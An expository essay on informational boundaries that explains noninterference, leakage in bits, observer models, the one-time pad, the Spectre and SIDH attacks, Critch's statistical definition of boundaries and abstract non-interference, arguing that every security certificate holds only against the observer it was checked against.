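# Informational boundaries and observers stronger than those they were checked against

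## Secrets, outputs and observers

An informational boundary is a claim that a system's outputs do not reveal something it should keep secret. A statistical office makes such a claim when it publishes national trade totals and promises that nobody can use them to work out a single firm's sales. The designers of an operating system make one when they let people with different security clearances share a machine. People usually check such claims before relying on them, and computer scientists have developed a fairly settled vocabulary for doing so.

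The *secret* is the value or fact that the boundary should protect. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) gives a user's password, social security number and current location as examples. An *output* is anything the system releases that the model of it lists as observable, such as text on a screen or a published table. A real machine also gives off heat and takes time to answer, but these are not outputs if the model leaves them out. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer assumed that a single function captures everything a system gives its users. They added that users can presumably learn things in ways outside the system, which they did not try to describe.

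An *observer* is anyone or anything that receives outputs and may draw conclusions about the secret. Security researchers mostly write "adversary" or "attacker", but an observer need not be hostile or human. A *certificate* is a proof or test result supporting the claim that a boundary holds against a modelled observer, the one the checker had in mind.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference while working at the research institute SRI International. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's use of a certain set of commands has no effect on what the second group can see. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) calls this definition a point of reference for most of the literature on information flow. SRI credits noninterference with giving a formal basis to military systems in which people of several clearance levels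 use one computer.

The formal version treats the system as a machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if, for every possible history of commands, the second group sees the same thing at the end when the machine runs the full history as when it runs the history without the first group's commands. Goguen and Meseguer illustrate this with a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands for creating, writing, changing and deleting the file do not interfere with a certain user, then every time she asks for the file the machine must report that there is no such file, whatever her colleagues have done with it.

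For a deterministic program, one whose inputs completely fix its outputs, the definition becomes simpler still. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, sets it out for programs whose variables carry a label, public or hidden. The program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that agree on the public inputs also agree on the public outputs. Writing F(h, p) for what the program prints when the hidden input is h and the public input is p, the condition is

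F(h₁, p) = F(h₂, p) for all h₁, h₂ and p.

Two one-line programs show it at work. In both, h is a hidden number and p is a public one:

- `print p`
- `print p + (h mod 2)`

The expression h mod 2 is the remainder when h is divided by 2, so it is 0 when h is even and 1 when h is odd. The program `print p` passes, since h does not appear in it. The program `print p + (h mod 2)` fails, and two runs are enough to prove it. With p = 10, it prints 10 when h = 4 and 11 when h = 7. An observer who knows p can subtract it from the printed number to learn whether h is odd. One can detect the failure only by comparing runs, because nothing looks wrong in a single run that prints 11.

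A program can violate noninterference without copying any part of the hidden number into the output. Pucella gives the example of a program that adds 1 to the hidden variable if that variable is zero, and otherwise adds 1 to the public variable. Anyone who sees whether the public variable has changed learns whether the hidden one was zero. An ordinary login screen also violates noninterference, because rejecting a wrong password rules out one candidate for the right one. Nobody would give up login screens to avoid such a tiny leak, which is one reason noninterference is too strict a demand for many useful systems.

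Noninterference proofs vary in what they certify. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications behind a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that complicate what the proofs imply for security. Goguen and Meseguer described four stages of the work: finding out what a community of users needs, stating that need as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical. A proof can therefore be correct and still not cover an output that the model omits.

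### Priors, posteriors and bits

Noninterference is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how much `print p + (h mod 2)` reveals. Measuring that requires describing what the observer believed beforehand. Her *prior* is the probability she assigns to each possible value of the secret before she sees the output, and her *posterior* is the probability she assigns to each value afterwards.

Suppose she knows that h is a whole number from 0 to 7 and has no reason to favour any value. Her prior is 1/8 for each. She knows that p is 10, and the program prints 11. This rules out the even values, so her posterior is 1/4 for each of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Her chance of guessing h in one try has risen from 1/8 to 1/4.

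A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Picking out one of eight equally likely numbers takes three such questions, so she began with three bits of uncertainty. Picking out one of four takes two, so the output supplied one bit. Slides for a 2025 course at Aarhus University give the formula as "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". Leakage is the general term for how much an output improves an observer's guesses. Researchers measure it in several ways, which happen to agree in this example.

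The figure can be checked by counting outputs. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) shows that the largest possible leakage from a deterministic system is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the observer could receive with her own inputs held fixed. If she can choose her inputs, the choice that gives the largest count is used. With p fixed, `print p + (h mod 2)` has two possible outputs, so it can leak at most 1 bit. The program `print p` has only one possible output, so it leaks 0 bits.

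An observer learns at most one bit here, and how much she learns depends on her prior. If she already knew that h was even, the program prints the 10 she expected and she learns nothing. If she had narrowed h down to 4 or 7, she learns its exact value from the output.

For systems less tidy than this one, researchers use a table, called a *channel*, that lists the probability P(y|x) that secret x produces output y. In the failing program, with p at 10, every even h has probability 1 of producing 10 and every odd h has probability 1 of producing 11. In the passing program every secret has the same row. The field still works with these objects: *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) models a system as a channel from secret inputs to public outputs and combines it with a prior in the same way. Writing π(x) for the prior probability of x, and P(y) for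 the overall probability of output y, the posterior is

P(x|y) = π(x) · P(y|x) / P(y).

For h = 3 and the output 11 this comes to (1/8 × 1) / (1/2), which is the 1/4 found above.

*An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) states the usual assumption that the adversary knows both the prior and the channel, and can therefore compute every posterior. This is reasonable to assume of any observer of a one-line program. But when a system turns a person's life into several thousand words of text, nobody has the table that defines the channel, and readers differ greatly in how well they can approximate it.

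### The four parts of an observer model

To establish what an observer can infer, a description of the observer needs to cover only its view, background knowledge, inferential power and goal. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (Wagner and Eckhoff, 2015), a survey of more than eighty ways to measure privacy, sorts adversaries by a longer list of features, such as whether they are inside or outside the system and whether they can interfere or only watch.

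An observer's *view* is the set of things the observer can see or tell apart. A neighbour on the pavement can see whether the lights in a house are on. If the house has a smart meter, the electricity company receives a detailed record of how much electricity it uses through the day and night.

*Background knowledge* is what the observer knew before the output arrived. A list of places that an unnamed phone has visited means little to a stranger, but a colleague who knows where everyone in the office lives may recognise the phone's owner. Background knowledge includes general regularities as well as particular facts, so even someone who has never met the owner can guess that the place where the phone stays overnight is a home.

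*Inferential power* is how well an observer turns the view and the background knowledge into correct guesses. Two observers can share a view and all the relevant facts and still reach different answers. For example, two people may look at the same half-filled sudoku and know the same rules, but only one can say which digit belongs in the top corner. In practice the line between power and knowledge is blurred, since the better player has probably learned some patterns from earlier puzzles.

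The *goal* is what the observer wants to find out, and it determines what counts as success. A burglar who looks at the meter readings wants to know whether the house is empty tonight, while a shop wants to know whether the family owns a tumble dryer. *A novel reconstruction attack on foreign-trade official statistics* (2022), which applies the channel model to a Brazilian case, assumes an adversary who wants to guess the secret correctly in one attempt. After `print p + (h mod 2)` has printed 11, an observer with that goal is still wrong three times in four, but one who only wanted to know whether h was odd has succeeded.

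These choices affect the evaluation of a system. Wagner and Eckhoff warn that an evaluation with a weak adversary model can overestimate privacy, and that two protective technologies can be compared only under the same model. They add that anyone who uses a metric with no adversary model is implicitly assuming a limited adversary, whose attacks use only the properties of the data that the metric measures.

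### Dependence and usable dependence

An output *depends* on a secret if changing the secret would change the probabilities of the various outputs. This is a property of the system alone. The dependence is *usable* if a particular reader can make better guesses about the secret with the output than without it, so usability is a property of the system and the reader together. No reader, however clever, can gain anything from an output that doesn't depend on the secret. When the output does depend on it, one reader may gain a great deal and another nothing. For example, the printed digits of a proper sudoku completely determine the corner digit, but they don't help someone who can't solve the puzzle.

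Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. Under mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of dependence, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans, because an agent with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The measure assumes an agent that can use prediction schemes of any complexity. Xu and colleagues then consider a message encrypted with RSA, a common method in which the encryption key is public. With unlimited computation, either version of the message can be worked out from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. Any human reader will still predict far better from the plain version, because decryption makes the existing dependence usable.

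The designers of an encryption scheme create the gap between dependence and use deliberately and have reasons to think it wide, but in other cases the gap exists only because nobody has noticed the dependence yet. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on photographs of the back of the eye. The model identified the patient's sex correctly in 86.5% of cases on data from the same collection and in 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere, where a coin toss would be right half the time. The lower figure suggests that some of what the model had learned was peculiar to the first collection. Clinicians know of no feature in such photographs that distinguishes men from women. This is weaker evidence that they cannot tell the difference than their score on the same pictures would be, but the model's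 accuracy is enough to show that the photographs depend on sex. A later paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, reports that the features behind such predictions remain elusive, even with heat maps that mark which parts of an image the model relies on.

Formal work on security has tended to reason about what follows from an observer's view, not what a given observer could work out. Pucella ended his survey by saying he thought further progress would require a deeper understanding of resource-bounded knowledge, meaning what a reasoner with limited means can know. Goguen and Meseguer said at the outset that their approach does not address the use of logic or statistics to infer unauthorised information from authorised information.

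Suppose a hospital wants to share its eye photographs without revealing the patients' sex. It removes the names and records and asks its most experienced ophthalmologists whether they can still tell. They truthfully say they can't, so the hospital releases the photographs. But the test covered only those ophthalmologists, and the next observer may be a model like the one Korot and Pontikos trained.

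## The argument that every certificate names an observer

The hospital tested its photographs on one group of readers and then released them to everybody. The case against doing that is an argument in four steps:

1. To claim a boundary is to claim that certain observations reveal little about a secret.
2. Whoever checks the claim chooses those observations, and also chooses what the reader knows and how well the reader reasons.
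3. Real readers can see more, know more or reason better than the chosen one.
4. So a certificate carries over to a real reader only if the modelled observer is at least as strong in every respect that matters.

A secret may well be safe from a reader stronger than the modelled observer, but the certificate gives no reason to think so.

The checker's choice of observer is easiest to see in recent work on processors. A leakage contract lists what a processor may reveal as it runs each instruction, so that programmers know where they must not put secrets. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) models the attacker as a function, ATK, which takes the processor's internal state at each clock cycle and returns what the attacker observes. Testing a processor against a contract means comparing two runs that start with the same internal settings but different data. If the contract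 lists the same revelations for both runs, the attacker must receive the same sequence of observations from both. This is Goguen and Meseguer's comparison of runs, with the observer included as an explicit mathematical term. The processor satisfies the contract "with respect to attacker ATK", and checking it against a different attacker requires a different function.

A proof against one attacker sometimes covers another. Suppose one attacker sees the exact time of every request to memory and another sees only the total number of requests. The second attacker's total can be worked out from the first attacker's list of times, so any two runs that look alike to the first also look alike to the second, and a proof against the first covers both. But many pairs of observers cannot be ranked like this. *Granite* (2026), a method for proving that processor designs satisfy leakage contracts, includes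 a case study in which the observations are the signals on certain wires of an external connection, cycle by cycle. The threat model includes digital timing and excludes power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. A proof of this kind covers anyone who watches those signals, but not someone who stands beside the machine with an antenna, even if that person has no access to the wires. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) lists other attacks that relied on microphones, high-resolution cameras and the ambient light sensors of smartphones.

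An observer's strength in one respect doesn't make up for its weakness in another. The hospital's ophthalmologists knew more about eyes than an image classifier does, but they were not a fair substitute for one.

### One bit and a coin toss

The one-time pad shows that some certificates hold however clever the reader is, although the argument seems to imply that a cleverer reader could undermine any of them. Shannon analysed ciphers of this kind in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which asks how well a cipher holds up against a codebreaker with unlimited time and manpower. He called secrecy perfect if, for every message the codebreaker might intercept, her posterior equals her prior, whatever that prior was.

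The smallest case has a message of one bit. Let m be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The sender and the receiver have tossed a fair coin in advance and both know the result, k, which is also 0 or 1. The sender transmits

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The receiver computes c ⊕ k and gets m back.

An eavesdropper intercepts c = 1. She thought beforehand that the answer was "yes" with probability 0.9. If the message is "yes", then c is 1 when the coin gave 0, which has probability 1/2. If the message is "no", then c is 1 when the coin gave 1, which also has probability 1/2. The overall probability of seeing c = 1 is therefore 1/2, and her posterior is

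P(m = 1 | c = 1) = (0.9 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 0.9.

The factor of 1/2 cancels for any prior she started with. In the channel matrix, the rows for "yes" and "no" are identical.

A faster computer would not help her. Any procedure she runs can use only c, what she already knew, and perhaps some random numbers she generates. Since c behaves like a fair coin toss whichever message the sender chose, the probability of each answer is the same for both messages. She can try both keys, but one gives "yes" and the other gives "no", and she cannot tell which key is right. Her best strategy is to ignore c and guess "yes", which is right nine times in ten, the same as if she had intercepted nothing.

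The certificate still depends on what she can see. If she catches sight of the coin, she reads the message at once. A less obvious way to widen her view is to let her intercept a second message that the sender has encrypted with the same coin toss. Then

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

because the two copies of k cancel. She now knows whether the two answers agree. Suppose she gave each a probability of 0.9 of being "yes", independently of the other. If the intercepted bits differ, one answer is "yes" and the other "no", and her probability that the first is "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If they are equal, the answers are both "yes" (prior probability 0.81) or both "no" (0.01), and the probability rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. The arithmetic that protected one message is still correct, but it was about an observer who sees one intercepted bit for each toss.

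Shannon himself noticed a gap in the view. He wrote in a footnote that a purist might object, because the enemy learns that somebody has sent a message. His remedy was to add a blank to the possible messages, and to encrypt and send it whenever there is nothing to report.

The result holds for every prior on m, so the eavesdropper may know anything about the sender's habits, but she must know nothing about the toss. If she has examined the coin and found that it gives 0 six times in ten, intercepting c = 1 raises her probability of "yes" from 0.9 to about 0.93.

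A certificate is therefore always relative to a view and to what the observer knows about anything the proof treats as random. It is relative to the observer's inferential power only when the view depends on the secret and the secret is safe because that dependence is hard to exploit. The view does not depend on the secret with the one-time pad or `print p`. It does with ordinary encryption, as in Xu and colleagues' RSA example, so the proof must also make an assumption about the observer's skill.

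### Two ways for a certificate to fail

A certificate can fail because the real reader sees something that the modelled observer didn't. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known recent case, a family of attacks on processors called Spectre. The attacks exploit speculative execution, which processors use to save time. When a program reaches a fork and the processor is still waiting for the number that decides which way to go, it predicts the way and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, the processor throws away the results and goes back to the fork.

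Take a program that contains the line

`if (x < size) y = table[list[x] * 256]`

The attacker supplies x. The condition is there to prevent anyone from reading past the end of `list`. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the line repeatedly with permitted values of x, until the processor predicts that the condition will be true.
2. The attacker supplies a value of x so large that `list[x]` is a secret byte somewhere else in the program's memory. The attacker has also made sure that `size` is not in the cache, the small fast memory where the processor keeps recently used data, so checking the condition takes a long time.
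3. While it waits, the processor follows its prediction. It reads the secret byte and uses the value to decide which part of `table` to load into the cache.
4. The processor discovers that x was too large and discards the result, so y doesn't change. As *SoK* (2021), a review of software defences against Spectre, explains, this rollback erases the effects that a programmer can see but leaves the changes to the cache in place.
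5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places in `table` that the byte could have selected. One comes back much faster than the rest, and its position is the value of the byte.

The last step takes almost no inferential power. The sample program that Kocher and colleagues published counts a read as fast if the processor's timer advances by no more than 80 during the read. By repeating the procedure, they read the whole memory of a victim program they had written for the purpose. They also wrote an attack in JavaScript, the language web pages use, that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

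Many proofs about the safety of software had used a model of the processor in which this attack is invisible. Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, distinguish a processor's architectural state from its microarchitectural state. The architectural state consists of the registers and memory that a programmer works with. The microarchitectural state also includes details such as the contents of the cache, so many microarchitectural states correspond to a single architectural state. If the secret byte is 65 in one run and 66 in another, the two runs can end in the same architectural state with different parts of `table` in the cache. An observer who sees only registers and memory cannot tell the runs apart, and a proof that compares only what this observer sees will miss the leak. Mcilroy and colleagues wrote that side channels outside the architectural model call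 into question proofs of type safety, one of the properties that programming languages rely on to keep one piece of code from accessing another's data. Those proofs were still sound for an observer who could not measure time.

Researchers published timing attacks on cryptography in 1996, and by 2018 some designers of cryptographic software already included cache timing in the view. Spectre affected their defences too because, as Kocher and colleagues pointed out, those defences considered only the instructions that a program "officially" executed. The accepted account of what a processor does left out the work it later discards. Describing a view correctly therefore requires knowing both which instruments the observer has and how the system produces their readings.

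Researchers repaired the definition by expanding what the observer is assumed to see. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) uses a property called speculative non-interference, which compares what a program leaks in a model without speculation to what it leaks in a model that includes it. The repaired property still specifies what the observer can see, and many things could be added. Kocher and colleagues concluded that almost any observable effect of speculative execution could carry a secret, including how busy the processor's arithmetic unit is. The Chrome engineers knew of no comprehensive defence in software. They stopped relying on the programming language to keep secrets and began separating code into different processes.

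A certificate can also fail when the modelled observer has a complete view but too little skill. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a method for two people to agree on a secret key through messages that anyone may read. The messages include extra data about each person's secret, called torsion point information. The protocol published this data, so nobody had overlooked it. But *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* (2022) observed that most of the research cited in support of SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH, studied how hard it would be to find the secret without the extra data, and that the difficulty of that problem was not enough to make SIKE secure.

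In July 2022 the American standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new encryption methods. Soon afterwards, Castryck and Decru presented an attack that uses the extra data (*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, 2023). According to a preliminary version of their paper, the attack broke one proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Castryck and Decru used only information that earlier analysts had also seen. The remedy after Spectre, adding signals to the view, could not have helped here because the view already included the signal they used.

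### A boundary defined without an observer

One might object that these are all artificial systems, in which somebody had to decide what counted as an output, while a cell or a person has a boundary whether or not anyone has modelled a reader. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define such boundaries in purely statistical terms. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes his short version, "the approximate causal separation of regions" in a physical or abstract space. Examples include a cell membrane and a digital firewall. If the definition works, it seems to be a counterexample to the argument, because it contains no observer.

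The full version is in Critch (2022), *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It divides the state of the entire world at each time t into four parts:

- **Vₜ**, the viscera, is the inside of the living system.
- **Aₜ**, the active boundary, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as a person's speech and movements.
- **Pₜ**, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mainly controls, such as the stimulation of her eyes and ears.
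- **Eₜ**, the environment, is everything else.

The four parts together describe the world in full detail, with nothing left out and nothing counted twice. Critch then defines two quantities. Infiltration measures influence that gets in without passing through the boundary, and exfiltration measures influence that gets out in the same way:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

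Exfil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ) )

Here φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and t + 1 is the moment after t. Mut(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, computed under φ. It is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Agg is a rule for combining the values from different times into one number, such as their average or their maximum.

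Exfiltration is how much the inside would help to predict what happens next outside, given full knowledge of the boundary and the surroundings. If both quantities are zero, the boundary separates inside from outside perfectly. Critch expects real boundaries to do so only approximately, and calls them "approximate directed Markov blankets". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies on one side of it statistically irrelevant to what lies on the other. "Directed" refers to the separate channels for outward and inward influence.

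Suppose a woman is thinking of a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a scanner in the next room picks up the number directly from her brain, learning Vₜ would remove one bit of uncertainty about the scanner's next reading, so exfiltration at that moment is one bit. If she says the number aloud and a microphone records it, exfiltration is zero, because her speech is part of Aₜ and, once Aₜ is known, her thoughts don't help predict what the microphone will pick up.

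The objection is strong regarding the observer's power. Mutual information doesn't depend on a reader's skill, as in the case of intercepted messages that Xu and colleagues imagined. If an implant broadcast the woman's thoughts in a cipher that nobody could break, the broadcast would still count in full toward exfiltration. Eₜ also includes every antenna and stopwatch in existence, so the view is as wide as it could be. Zero exfiltration would rule out a Spectre-like leak past the official outputs to any reader. Critch thinks that such quantities have a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning", and for that reason suggests that very different kinds of living system could agree to respect them.

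However, zero exfiltration doesn't mean that the inside is secret. A poker player's twitch belongs to the active boundary, so an opponent can work out her whole hand from it without any exfiltration. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an explanation of Critch's definition for general readers, describes exfiltration in terms of privacy and mind-reading, and contrasts reading someone's mind directly with reading her words and actions. That contrast is less comforting when the person reading her words and actions is a very good predictor. A commenter on the same post made a similar complaint about inward influence, saying that knowing attackers can reach you only through the expected channels doesn't help much.

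One could answer by no longer treating the active boundary as already known, so that the measure also counts what her actions reveal. The result would still depend on where one draws the lines between the four parts. If the woman keeps a notebook, a burglar who photographs it has caused exfiltration if the notebook belongs to her viscera, but not if it belongs to the environment. The lines are harder to draw for things that move. When a grasshopper jumps, different regions of space become its inside and its surface, so a boundary made of fixed regions has to be very large to contain every possible jump. The researcher Abram Demski once argued on such grounds that boundaries are not Markov blankets. He later withdrew the argument, and a commenter on the post replied that a blanket defined through statistical independence need not consist of fixed regions. That may solve the problem for grasshoppers,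 but somebody still has to specify which variables make up the blanket.

The value also depends on φ. Suppose a camera points at the page where the woman writes her secrets, and the page counts as part of her viscera. If φ contains only histories in which the page stays blank, there is no uncertainty about the page for the camera to remove, so exfiltration through the camera is zero. If φ instead makes the page carry a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the camera records it, exfiltration is one bit, even though the room and the camera are the same. The one-time pad doesn't have this weakness because its proof holds for every prior.

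Critch builds φ from a rule for how the world changes from one moment to the next and a distribution over starting states. One could keep the rule fixed and demand zero exfiltration for every starting distribution. Then changing the viscera alone could not change the probabilities of what happens next at the passive boundary or in the environment. This is a form of noninterference, and it doesn't depend on a choice of φ. But living things don't satisfy it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* concedes that real boundaries leak, and gives the example of a person's brain waves, which spread into the fields around her. For real boundaries, we therefore have to ask how large the leak is, and its size depends on φ.

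The choice of Agg matters here too. Suppose the system releases a 40-bit password once in a million time steps and otherwise leaks nothing. The maximum leakage per step is 40 bits, but the average is 0.00004 bits, which makes the boundary look excellent.

Finally, no one has a complete description of the world from which to calculate these quantities, so people have to estimate them from data. The natural way is to train two predictors. One uses the boundary and the surroundings to predict what happens next outside, and the other also uses measurements of the inside. The estimate of exfiltration is how much better the second predictor scores than the first, in bits. If both predictors were perfect, this would equal the conditional mutual information. But if the implant broadcasts in a cipher that neither predictor can work out, the estimate may be zero when the true value is large. Errors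 can also push the estimate too high, and testing alone cannot certify that the true value is zero. Two laboratories studying the same woman could report different figures, and the lower one might come from the laboratory with the weaker predictor.

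## Finding the strongest observer a program is safe against

For every certificate described so far, somebody chose an observer first and then checked the system. *Abstract Non-Interference* (Giacobazzi and Mastroeni, 2004) gives a method that instead starts from the program and derives the strongest observer who can watch it without learning anything about the secret.

Abstract non-interference makes the observer a parameter of noninterference. The ordinary property assumes an observer who sees every public value exactly, and many programs that fail it would be safe against an observer who sees less. Mastroeni's (2005) doctoral thesis, *Abstract Non-Interference*, which develops the theory, gives the example of a loop that adds 2 to a public number a secret number of times. The final public number depends on the secret, so the loop violates noninterference. But adding 2 never changes whether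 a number is even or odd, so someone who can see only whether the public number is even or odd learns nothing about the secret.

### Observers as groupings

In the simplest case, an *abstraction* sorts values into groups so that an observer cannot tell apart the values within a group. A shop's website that shows "in stock" instead of the number of items on the shelf gives its visitors an abstraction with two groups, zero and everything else. An observer of parity also has two groups, the even and the odd numbers. An exact observer has a separate group for every number, and a blind one has a single group for all of them.

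One observer is stronger than another if she can tell apart every pair of values that the other can, and at least one more. Someone who sees remainders after division by 4 is stronger than a parity observer, because the remainder also shows whether the number is even. An observer who sees remainders after division by 3 is neither stronger nor weaker than the parity observer, because she can tell 1 from 3 but not 1 from 4, while the parity observer can tell 1 from 4 but not 1 from 3. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) represents information by grouping together the values an observer cannot tell apart, and calls the ordered collection of all such groupings the lattice of information.

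Giacobazzi and Mastroeni took their abstractions from abstract interpretation, a theory for analysing programs by tracking properties of values instead of the values themselves. For example, an analyser can determine that the product of two negative numbers is positive from their signs alone. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni treat the attacker as an analyser of this sort.

### The narrow and the general version

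An observer may see the public input with one degree of detail and the output with another, so the definition has two abstractions. Write η(p) for the group in which the observer places the public input p, and ρ(o) for the group in which she places the output o. As before, F(h, p) is the output for secret h and public input p. The *narrow* version of abstract non-interference requires that

if η(p₁) = η(p₂), then ρ(F(h₁, p₁)) = ρ(F(h₂, p₂)), for all h₁, h₂, p₁ and p₂.

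A program is safe against an observer if any two runs whose public inputs look alike to her also have outputs that look alike to her. If she sees both the public inputs and the outputs exactly, this is ordinary noninterference.

A program can fail the narrow version without leaking anything. Mastroeni's example adds 2 to its public input and never uses the secret. The observer sees the sign of the input and the parity of the output. The inputs 2 and 3 look the same to her because both are positive, but she can distinguish their outputs because 4 is even and 5 is odd. This difference comes entirely from the public input. Mastroeni calls this a deceptive flow.

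The *general* version avoids deceptive flows by running the program on a whole group of public inputs at once. Write F(h, η(p)) for the set of all outputs that secret h can produce as the public input ranges over the group of p. The requirement is that

ρ(F(h₁, η(p))) = ρ(F(h₂, η(p))), for all h₁, h₂ and p,

where ρ of a set can be read as the collection of groups into which its members fall. With positive inputs, the program that adds 2 can produce 3, 4, 5 and so on, which include both odd and even numbers whatever the secret is. It passes.

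The general version also covers some observers that no grouping of single numbers can describe. Suppose an analyser records only the lowest and highest values a variable might take. It can tell any two numbers apart but not the sets {2, 7} and {2, 4, 6, 7}, since both run from 2 to 7. Hunt and Mastroeni showed in *The PER Model of Abstract Non-Interference* (2005) that replacing all abstractions with groupings does not change the narrow version but loses such cases from the general one.

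### One program and several observers

Take the program `print 2*h*h + p`, whose output is

o = 2h² + p,

where h is secret, p is public, and both can be any whole number, positive, negative or zero. Suppose for now that every observer knows p exactly, in which case the narrow and general versions agree.

An observer who sees only parity learns nothing, because 2h² is always even. This means o has the same parity as p, which she already knew.

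An observer who sees only remainders after division by 4 learns whether h is odd. If h is even, it equals 2k for some whole number k, and 2h² = 8k², which leaves remainder 0. If h is odd, it equals 2k + 1, and 2h² = 8k² + 8k + 2, which leaves remainder 2. With p = 5, the secret h = 4 gives 37, which leaves remainder 1, as 5 does, while h = 3 gives 23, which leaves remainder 3.

An exact observer learns the absolute value of h by subtracting p from the output, halving the result and taking the square root. If p is 5 and the output is 23, she gets (23 − 5)/2 = 9, so she knows that h is 3 or −3 but can't tell which from the output.

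We could keep testing observers like this without knowing when to stop. The observer of remainders modulo 3 is no stronger than the parity observer, yet he learns whether h is a multiple of 3, because 2h² leaves remainder 0 if it is and 2 if it isn't.

### Deriving the strongest harmless observer

The alternative is to let the program determine the groups. Keep the assumption that the observer knows p, and build the finest grouping of outputs that tells her nothing about h:

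1. Fix p and list the outputs that different secrets can produce. They are p, p + 2, p + 8, p + 18, p + 32 and so on.
2. Put all of these in one group, since an observer who could tell two of them apart would learn something about h. In particular, h = 0 gives p and h = 1 gives p + 2, so p and p + 2 must share a group.
3. Repeat this for every p. Now 0 is with 2, 2 is with 4, and 4 is with 6, so all the even numbers are in one group. In the same way, all the odd numbers are in one group.
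4. Check whether anything forces these two groups together. Since 2h² is even, no single p can produce both an even and an odd output, so nothing does.

The strongest harmless observer therefore sees exactly whether the output is odd or even.

The third step relies on the fact that if two outputs each share a group with a third, they must share a group with each other. No single p can produce both 0 and 4, because that would require two square numbers that differ by 2, and there are none. They end up together only because each shares a group with 2. Hunt and Mastroeni point out that the pairs a program directly forces together need not form a grouping, so their construction adds the missing pairs. They prove that the result is the strongest harmless observer, and that any other observer is harmless only if she never separates two outputs that this one puts together.

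For o = 2h² + p, this leaves only the parity observer and the blind one. If an observer can tell two even numbers apart, she can also tell apart some neighbours c and c + 2 in the range between them. When p = c, these are the outputs for h = 0 and h = 1, so the program is not safe against her. The same holds for odd numbers. A check of whether the program is secure would have returned only "no". The derivation finds the strongest observer the program is secure against, and it covers every possible grouping of outputs, including those nobody thought of testing.

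The strongest observer a program is safe against is sometimes one that few people would have thought of. Mastroeni's thesis has a second loop, which doubles a public number a number of times set by the secret. This loop is not safe against an observer who sees parity, since doubling 3 once gives 6, which is even. On non-negative whole numbers, the strongest harmless observer sees the number with all its factors of 2 removed (its odd part). She sees 3, 6, 12 and 24 all as 3, so doubling never changes what she sees. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni suggest comparing the secrecy of programs by comparing these observers, but this doesn't always rank one program above another. The loop that adds 2 is safe against an observer who sees parity, and the loop that doubles is safe against one who sees the odd part, but neither observer is stronger than the other.

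A strong harmless observer does not always see much of the program she is watching. If we remove p from the example, the program prints 2h². The possible outputs 0, 2, 8, 18 and so on must share a group, but the observer can tell numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 apart because they never appear. She is therefore far stronger than a parity observer, even though every output of this program looks the same to her.

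### What a stronger observer receives

The same framework describes what leaks to an observer who is too strong for the program to be safe. It does this by grouping the secrets instead of the outputs. Two values of h belong together if, for every p, the observer sees the same thing with either. For o = 2h² + p and an observer who knows p, the groups are as follows.

| What the observer sees of o | Secrets she cannot tell apart | What she learns about h |
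|---|---|---|
| Parity | All of them | Nothing |
| Remainder modulo 4 | All even h; all odd h | Whether h is odd |
| Remainder modulo 8 | All even h; all odd h | Whether h is odd |
| Remainder modulo 16 | Odd h; multiples of 4; other even h | Whether 2 divides h, and whether 4 does |
| Exact value | h and −h | The size of h |

Seeing the output's remainder modulo 8 instead of modulo 4 gives the observer more detail about the output but no more information about h. Extra detail can never reduce what she learns about h, though. A later survey, *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (Mastroeni, 2013), describes a formal relation in which less information remains protected as the attacker's analysis becomes more precise.

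Even the exact observer can't learn the sign of h, because squaring removes it. The general definition can account for this with a third abstraction, which specifies the property of the secret that must stay hidden. For an exact observer who knows p, the program is unsafe if all of h is secret, but safe if only its sign is.

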